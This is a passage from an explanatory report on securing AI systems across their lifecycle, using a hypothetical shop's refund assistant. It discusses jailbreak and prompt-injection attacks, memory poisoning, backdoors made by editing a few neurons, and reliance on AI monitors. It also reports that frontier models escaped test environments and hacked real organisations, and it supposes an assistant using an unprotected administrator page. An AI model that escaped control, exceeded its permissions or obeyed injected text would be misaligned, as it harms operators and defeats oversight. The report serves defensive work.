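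The final design clearly uses much less computation, but its gain in security is less certain. At the first design's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries come at random, that rate would still give a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the final design's better result may be partly luck. In 1,736 hours, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But nobody in the paid programme had found one against the third design either, and experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

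The results support combining different kinds of filter. The probe and the external filter made less similar errors than two external filters did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe and a small filter together did better than a pair of external filters that used more compute.

In the two-stage design, the second filter checks only what the probe flags, so the system misses every attack the probe misses, and its overall miss rate is not the product of the two stages' rates. Developers therefore set the probe to flag even slightly suspicious traffic and rely on the second filter to clear what is harmless.

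Filters for agents have also done well in tests. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, Meta's LlamaFirewall, a set of three filters, cut successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.7%. On a separate private dataset, one of these filters caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. If the shop received 1,000 emails a day, one of them malicious, a filter with those rates would miss roughly one attack in six and raise about 25 false alarms a day, so staff would soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

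Such figures also provide little evidence of how well a filter stops an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

### Where agents have few tested defences

Layers can back each other up only if they cover the same attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of training that stops a model memorising private records, which doesn't protect those records if users can retrieve them directly through the search tool. A system with five controls could therefore have only one against a particular threat.

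Chu mapped 116 papers on agent security to find gaps in published defences. He divides an agent system into seven parts, including memory, tools, cooperation between agents and outside suppliers, and divides attacks into four kinds by how they unfold over time, from those that work at once to those that build up over many sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. Of the 28 combinations, seven have no published defence, and three of those seven already have documented attacks. The seven include both of the slower kinds of attack through outside suppliers.

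Chu's collection contains only 18 papers on defences and leaves out most unpublished industry practice, so some empty combinations are unsurprising. The three combinations with known attacks and no published defence are therefore better evidence of a real problem than the total of seven.

Testing has a wider gap, since none of the benchmarks in the survey covers either of the slower kinds of attack. Suppose the shop lets its assistant keep notes about customers. An email in March could plant a false note that a customer's claims need no evidence, and the note could affect a refund in June. One attack that Chu describes used ordinary questions to get false entries into an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts. A defence may well exist, but the shop cannot compare products without a suitable benchmark. Until it can, it should probably keep such notes away from refund decisions, or let only employees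 write them.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also call for better tests of agents that keep information over time or work in groups. They cite Chu's survey, so the two calls are not fully independent.

### When another layer makes things worse

Some people object that every extra layer is one more thing to attack. A new filter processes strangers' emails, needs updates, and may have its own credentials and software packages. The LiteLLM attackers seem to have gained access through a security tool.

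Layers can also interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small language model from 2023 and attacked them separately and together. One safeguard, a separate model that checks requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection. It cut successful attacks from 74% to 3%, although a different type of attack with a much smaller budget still succeeded 19% of the time. The other six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone and the 47% predicted from the separate tests. None of the four pairs they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

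The full system wrongly refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused when tested on its own. One safeguard changed the model's instructions and another altered the user's words, so the others were no longer working under the conditions in which the researchers had tested them. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the system would presumably refuse ordinary customers less often.

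False confidence is harder to measure, but Kohli's results show how it could arise. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their votes had been statistically independent. An employee who saw nine approvals would have good reason to stop checking, but the approvals would be wrong in about one case in 11.

Imperfect diversity can still be worth having. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each version on a million test inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average. Groups of three that decided by majority vote averaged 131 failures, about two thirds fewer, even though many versions failed on the same inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. These failures were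 accidental, however, and an attacker would look for the inputs on which all three versions go wrong.

The shop can also limit how much a new layer adds to the attack surface. An attacker gains little by taking over a filter that runs in its own sandbox, has no credentials and can only accept or hold an email. The filter should also catch attacks that the existing layers miss. In Yang's tests, extra text patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate by about 20%, but added nothing to a system with three language models, which already caught those cases.

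To find this out, the shop has to run attacks and ordinary emails through the whole system with and without the new layer. It also has to decide what counts as a catch. One of Yang's models seemed to catch 21 actions that three others had missed, but in eight of those cases it had only referred the action to a human. If nobody at the shop has time to read referrals, they shouldn't count as catches.

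## Security work from first design to retirement

Tests of the whole system help the shop only if somebody runs them before each release and has the authority to stop the release. A secure development lifecycle settles this in advance by setting a task for each stage, the evidence it should produce, and a condition for moving on.

### NIST's profile and Microsoft's lifecycle

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), usually called SP 800-218A, extends NIST's existing framework for ordinary software to AI models. It divides each practice into tasks, gives each task a high, medium or low priority, and adds recommendations for AI. For example, secure code storage should also cover model weights, training pipelines and reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Under a new practice,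 developers should confirm the integrity of their training, testing and fine-tuning data before using it.

Booth and colleagues concede that some of this is hard. Developers can track the code that defines a model like any other code, but the final weights exist only after training, and records of everything that shaped them are usually incomplete. Booth and colleagues advise organisations to write down which parts the secure practices do not cover. The shop would start its list with the base model's original training data.

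They also expect several organisations to share the work, and suggest an agreement that says who is responsible for each task and how each party will show that its tasks are done. This suits a company that buys a model under contract. The shop downloaded its model for free and has no such agreement with the publisher, so any task the publisher skipped will remain undone unless the shop does it.

SP 800-218A does not cover deployment or operation, so the shop needs other guidance for monitoring and incidents. Microsoft's lifecycle covers more of these stages. In February 2026, Microsoft described a version for AI that adds six areas: threat modelling for AI, observability (being able to see what a system is doing), protection of AI memory, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft bases the work on six "pillars": research, policy, standards, enablement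 (tools and training for engineers), collaboration between disciplines, and continuous improvement.

Microsoft argues that security policy fails when teams treat it as a mechanical checklist, and that AI systems are too flexible for uniform rules. That is a good reason to let teams choose how they meet a requirement. It is less help in deciding whether to stop a release, because "collaboration" has no pass-or-fail test. Organisations therefore have to write their own release conditions.

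### Nine stages at the shop

| Stage | Task | Evidence | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide what the assistant may do; build the threat model | List of permitted actions and accepted risks | Every threat has a control, or a named manager has accepted it |
| Data intake | Check where emails, labels and help pages came from | Source records and dataset hash | Every example has a known origin, and a second person has checked a sample of labels |
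| Fine-tuning | Train in a separate environment | Record of the run, with hashes of the data, code and base model | The hashes match the approved versions |
| Integration | Connect the model to its tools | Permission list and results of the refund tests | No test produces a refund that the rules forbid |
| Adversarial testing | Attack the complete system | Every attempt and its result | No rule fails, and injected requests stay below the agreed rate |
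| Release | Sign and archive the version | Signed files and the approver's name | Staff have restored the previous version in a rehearsal |
| Monitoring | Review logs and alerts | Alerts, with what staff did about each | Service continues only while the logs and the off switch work |
| Update | Repeat every stage that the change affects | Comparison with the old version | The new version passes the current tests |
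| Disposal | Delete data and weights; revoke access | Deletion record | No working credential remains, and every surviving copy has an owner and an end date |

Dropping the idea at the requirements stage also wastes the least work. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners recommend considering the full range of solutions, including getting rid of low-value processes, before choosing an agent. If half the shop's emails ask where a parcel is, a tracking link in the dispatch email may remove most of them. ETSI requires a documented assessment of the business need and the security risks as part of the decision to create an AI system. It also requires developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need, such as image input on a model that only has to read text.

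Evidence is most useful when a tool produces it during the work. Booth and colleagues suggest configuring tools to do this, for example to produce an attestation of where a training dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it. The fine-tuning program can record the dataset's hash when it starts, whereas an employee who fills in a form three weeks later may record the hash of a different file.

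The shop should also set its conditions before it sees any results. A team that has spent two months on a new version will find it easy to decide that 12 successful attacks are acceptable. Waivers will sometimes be necessary, and Booth and colleagues ask organisations to justify them. The shop can require a manager's name and an expiry date on each waiver.

### Testing before release

ETSI requires developers to test what they release and system operators to test before deployment. The shop is both developer and system operator. It must also repeat evaluations on any released model it intends to use, which is reasonable because the publisher never tested the model with the shop's fine-tuning, system prompt or refund tool. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, independent testers with relevant technical skills.

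The refund rules and the model need different release conditions. The rules are ordinary code, so a program can test the refund service with 10,000 generated requests, including repeat refunds, refunds on other people's orders and refunds for more than the price. One wrongful payment should block the release, because an attacker who found the same gap could use it every time.

For the model, the shop has to agree on a tolerable rate and test enough to support it. If attempts are independent, being 95% confident that the rate is below p after seeing no successes requires n attempts, where

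n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The test requires 299 attempts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. At five seconds per attempt, the larger test takes just over four hours on one server.

The calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble the ones the shop will face. If the 2,995 emails are all paraphrases of the same trick, the result provides very little evidence about other tricks. Attackers also adapt, as the defeat of the 12 published defences showed, so the shop should reserve some days for human testers who can change their approach after each failure. The shop then adds their successful emails to the automatic test set for later versions.

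### What to log

ETSI requires system operators to log system and user actions for compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. It leaves the details to the operator. The shop can work them out by asking what an investigator would need if the $38 kettle refund turned out to be fraudulent:

- The versions of the model, system prompt, help-page index and refund rules that handled the case.
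- The email, the passages that the search returned, and the model's exact output.
- Every tool call with its arguments, and the identity behind it.
- The decision of each filter and rule, including refusals.
- The name of any employee who approved the refund, and what the approval screen displayed.

The log has to include the assistant's original output. With conventional software, an investigator can often run the same input again to see what happened, but the assistant picks its words partly at random, so a second run may produce a harmless reply.

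At 1,440 cases a day and 20 kilobytes per case, the logs take up about 10.5 gigabytes a year, which is easy to store. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the logs collect customers' addresses and complaints in one place. The shop should leave tokens and passwords out of the logs, restrict who can read the emails, and delete them after a fixed period. ETSI requires operators to tell end-users how the system uses and stores their data, including whether staff review it or the developer retrains on it.

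ETSI recommends analysing logs for security breaches and for slow changes in the system's behaviour, such as those that poisoned data can cause. At the shop, the most informative number may be how many improper refund requests the refund code rejects. If that number rises from 50 a month to 400 after an update, the model has probably become easier to manipulate or attackers have become more active, even though the shop has lost no money.

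### Ten practices for incidents

In October 2026, three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. The agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term.

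The table lists the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), with a possible application at the shop.

| Stage | Practices | Possible application at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Sandboxes, short-lived tokens and a switch for refunds; a drill every quarter |
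| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Alerts on unusual refunds; planted emails that should set off an alert |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Copy the affected sandbox; revoke its token and send refunds to staff |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work | Close the route, repeat the attack, then restart |
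| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Write to affected customers; report to the authorities; publish an account |

To prepare for incidents, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, strict limits on network access, and ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. They tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Organisations should also agree on severity scores and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, since the victim may notice an incident before the operator does.

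Some of these measures conflict. The shop deletes each sandbox when a case closes, which limits what an attacker can reach but also destroys the evidence. An alert should therefore freeze the sandbox and cancel the deletion. The shop also needs separate switches for refunds, order lookups and replies. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. With good logs, the shop could stop refunds and keep answering questions about delivery.

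Johnson reports that the guidance cautions companies against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models. That month, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because of the volume of data. The guidance is hard to follow in practice, since no team of people could read everything. As a workable compromise, people can examine what the monitors flag, plus a random sample of what they pass. The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. At the shop, a manager would decide when refunds resume, instead of an engineer facing a queue of angry customers.

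The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker instructed them. The definition therefore excludes the shop's most likely incident, a refund triggered by a hidden line in an email. It would cover a case where the assistant found an unprotected administrator page and used it to clear the returns queue faster.

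The distinction helps staff choose a remedy, but they cannot make it when the alert arrives because they see only a strange refund. The shop should begin both kinds of incident with the same steps and work out the cause afterwards.

### Why every model update needs new tests

Like the 2023 guidelines, ETSI's standard advises developers to treat a major update as a new version, and it recommends new security tests. It does not define "major", and the number of changed weights is a poor guide. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could give a capable agent a hidden malicious behaviour, making it a sleeper agent, by editing fewer than ten neurons (the small computing units inside a model).

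Microsoft also found that agents built on frontier models can identify such abnormal edits. This is useful for checking a suspicious file, but it does not show whether a legitimate update has made the assistant easier to manipulate. For example, if a publisher trains a new version to follow instructions more closely, that version might also follow more of the instructions it finds in emails.

The shop can decide how much to retest by what has changed. It should run the full set of test attacks for new weights, a new tool, or any edit to the system prompt or the fixed plans. A security fix to a software package might need only the refund tests and a smaller sample of attacks. ETSI also recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts, which people tend to edit casually because they look like ordinary text.

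Comparing two versions of a model takes more testing than one might expect. Suppose the old model let 3 of 1,000 attacks through and the new one lets 9 through. If the two were equally vulnerable, a result at least this bad for the new model would still occur about 7% of the time. The shop should hold the release and run more attacks before drawing a conclusion.

The shop hosts its own model, so it can choose when to update. A company that rents a model through an API depends on the provider, which may change the model suddenly. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned APIs so customers can test the new version while still using the old one.

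### A saved version to return to

The fastest way to fix a bad update is usually to restore the previous version. ETSI requires operators to prepare disaster recovery plans for attacks on AI systems, but only recommends that they ensure they can restore a known good state. Booth and colleagues give low priority to archiving the files of each release. This ranking seems mistaken for AI systems, because a misbehaving model has no faulty line of code to correct, so restoring an archived version may be the only quick fix.

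The archive has to contain the whole release, including the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, fixed plans, filter settings, help-page index and exact software packages. If the shop restores the old weights but keeps the new system prompt, it is running a combination nobody has tested.

One saved version may not be enough. If a backdoor arrived with the March release and staff discover it in June, the April and May versions probably contain it too, and the shop needs to restore February's. At 16 gigabytes each, two years of monthly releases take up 384 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The archive, like the signing key, needs a separate account.

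Restoring an old version also brings back its weaknesses. February's model may be vulnerable to an attack that the shop blocked in April, so staff should run the current tests on it and have a person handle all refunds in the meantime. Restoring a version doesn't recover money already paid or data already leaked.

### Disposal

When an organisation retires a model or system, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Similar duties apply when an organisation transfers a model or training data to somebody else, because security problems can be passed on with them.

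RAND lists decommissioning under the design stage as well as under operation. A customer's request to delete an email shows why. The shop can erase it from the inbox and the fine-tuning set within minutes. But if the model has memorised part of it, the shop has no simple way to remove that part from the weights, and each of the 24 archived versions may hold it too. Designers who plan for this from the start will remove personal details before fine-tuning and set a date for deleting old versions. Booth and colleagues suggest considering secure storage of training data for future reference. That conflicts with deletion, so somebody has to decide how long an investigation might need the data.

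Deleting the model is only part of retirement. The assistant's identity in the order service, its entries on firewall allowlists and its email address keep working until somebody removes them. Each is a route into the shop's other systems that nobody is watching after retirement.

### When AI writes the code and finds the flaws

Microsoft (2026) describes growing tension between developers and security teams as AI speeds up development. The company's lifecycle team says model updates and new tools outpace traditional reviews, leaving less time to test and to observe long-term effects.

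A small team that uses AI to write code may not have time to review it all properly. Suppose the shop's three programmers each used to submit five changes a week, and each change took half an hour to review, for a total of 7.5 hours. With AI writing most of the code, they submit 20 each, and review would take 30 hours. If they have only ten hours for it, they can review a third of the changes properly or spend ten minutes on each.

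SP 800-218A does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because it assumes that organisations should check all code before use. That rule is right, but it leaves the shop 20 hours short. Booth and colleagues say automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing AI model development, and suggest considering human approval for checks above a risk threshold. Microsoft similarly reserves human reviews for the most critical scenarios and assets. At the shop, these would be the refund service, the token service, the firewall rules and the tests that protect them. If six changes a week touch those parts, reviewing them takes three hours.

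Automated tests have to cover the other 54. An AI that misunderstands the refund policy may write faulty code and then a test that the code passes. Ron and colleagues found that many independently written AI programs failed on the same inputs, so having a different model write the tests helps less than it seems to. A person should therefore write the few tests that check the shop's rules, such as the rule that total refunds for an order never exceed its price, and the coding agent should not have permission to edit them.

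AI also helps both defenders and attackers find flaws faster. Microsoft planned to build advanced models into its lifecycle by April 2026 to find vulnerabilities and develop fixes, according to itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice, *Microsoft Security Exposure Management Secure Now*. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that intruders now use AI agents to automate stages of their attacks. By November 2026, CISA had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

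CISA says these tools let attackers work faster and try more organisations, but do not change the techniques they use or the flaws they target. The shop's existing controls are therefore still the right ones, but it has less time to apply fixes. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to exploit a newly published flaw and now need two. A shop that installs fixes after 14 days used to have six days to spare and is now exposed for 12 days.

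Slow release conditions would make this worse. If a committee that meets once a fortnight has to approve every change, the shop stays vulnerable while a fix waits for the next meeting. With automatic tests that finish in four hours, the shop can install an urgent fix the same day. An urgent fix also has to skip the cooldown on new packages, so somebody should confirm that it is genuine. If an organisation cannot install a fix at once, CISA advises it to consider taking the affected system offline or adding other controls. For example, if the flaw is in its image decoder, the shop could switch off photo uploads for a day.

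### Do lifecycles reduce vulnerabilities?

The best-known evidence that a secure development lifecycle works is still Microsoft's early comparison of two Windows versions. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the lifecycle from the effects of other changes, such as better programming tools or a shift in what attackers were looking for, although Microsoft now calls its lifecycle "proven".

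The number of published flaws can also rise as a product becomes safer. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and outsiders find 20% of them, so the public list has 20 entries. The maker then adopts a lifecycle that cuts the flaws to 60 and invites researchers to look harder. They find half, and the public list grows to 30. A company that discouraged researchers could see its list shrink while its product became less safe.

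The evidence is even thinner for AI systems. Booth and colleagues say that following the practices "should help" reduce the number of vulnerabilities, which is an expectation, not a measurement. RAND ranks its lifecycle controls by how much risk each could reduce, but it calculated the ranking from weighted lists of threats and did not observe any organisation using the controls. ETSI's standard and Microsoft's AI lifecycle are both less than a year old, so there has been little time to study either.

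There is better evidence for individual steps than for the complete process. PyPI's account of the LiteLLM attack gives good reason to believe that locked packages prevent some compromises, and a refund rule demonstrably blocks refunds that break it, but nobody has shown that a nine-stage process works better than a five-stage one.

The shop can at least measure how well it catches serious flaws by recording where it finds each one. If it catches 18 before release and customers or attackers reveal six afterwards, it caught 75% of the known ones. This percentage makes recent versions look better than they are, because their remaining flaws have had less time to appear, so the shop should compare versions at the same age.

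### What is voluntary and what binds

Most of these documents are not binding by themselves. A "shall" in EN 304 223 marks something an organisation must do to claim that it meets the standard. A customer can make the same provision binding by writing it into a contract. ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system conforms. Passing such an assessment would give the shop's business partners more assurance than a promise, but no general law requires the shop to take it.

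The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

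A support assistant for kettles is very unlikely to count as high-risk. If the shop used the same model to screen job applicants, that use would probably fall under the Act's employment category, and Article 15 would apply from December 2027. ETSI notes that the developers and system operators in its standard can be "providers" or "deployers" under the Act, but it does not present the standard as proof of compliance with Article 15. It also reminds all parties that data-protection law may apply, which is the more immediate duty for the shop.

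In the United States, NIST's newer guidance is unfinished. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, including language-model assistants and single agents, which would both suit the shop. By 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, it had produced a concept paper and one annotated outline. The outline is for predictive AI and does not cover the shop's case.

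The Cyber AI Profile is also a draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divided the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, and was open for comment until January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) collected the responses in August to inform the next draft. Participants raised the profile's stability over time, an understandable worry for anyone building a programme around it.

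SP 800-218A is finished and still in use. A 2023 executive order commissioned it, and although President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, NIST plans to draw on the publication for the new overlays.

### The paperwork complaint

Many security staff suspect that such processes produce documents instead of security. Practitioners in the Dutch interviews feared that compulsory threat modelling would turn into box-ticking. The people who write the processes share this worry. Booth and colleagues say their profile is not a checklist, and Tony Rice, a security manager at Microsoft, says of the company's lifecycle, "This isn't just about ticking boxes."

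Documenting security work is a burden for a small company. One count of ETSI's earlier specification found 72 trackable items. At two hours each, documenting them would take 144 hours, or 18 working days. If the company updated the records monthly, one employee would do almost nothing else and would soon start copying the previous month's answers.

Some provisions are easier than others to satisfy with paperwork alone. ETSI requires all staff to maintain awareness of the latest AI-related threats, and the obvious evidence is an attendance list, which does not show what staff learned. ETSI also requires organisations to create, test and maintain an incident plan. A record of how many minutes it took to stop refunds and restore the old model during a drill is hard to produce without holding the drill.

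The flexible approach Microsoft favours avoids pointless paperwork, but it makes weak work harder to detect. A team can always say it adapted the guidance to its own situation, and an outside customer cannot check this. The shop would probably do better with a few fixed conditions backed by automatically generated evidence, and with open discussion for threat modelling, where a form would narrow what people think about.

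The shop can then identify which decision each document could change. The team uses the inventory to decide whether news of a compromised package requires action, and the attack results to decide whether to release a version. If a condition has not stopped a release in two years, either the team has become very good at meeting it or nobody is applying it. The shop can find out which by submitting a version with a deliberately broken refund rule.
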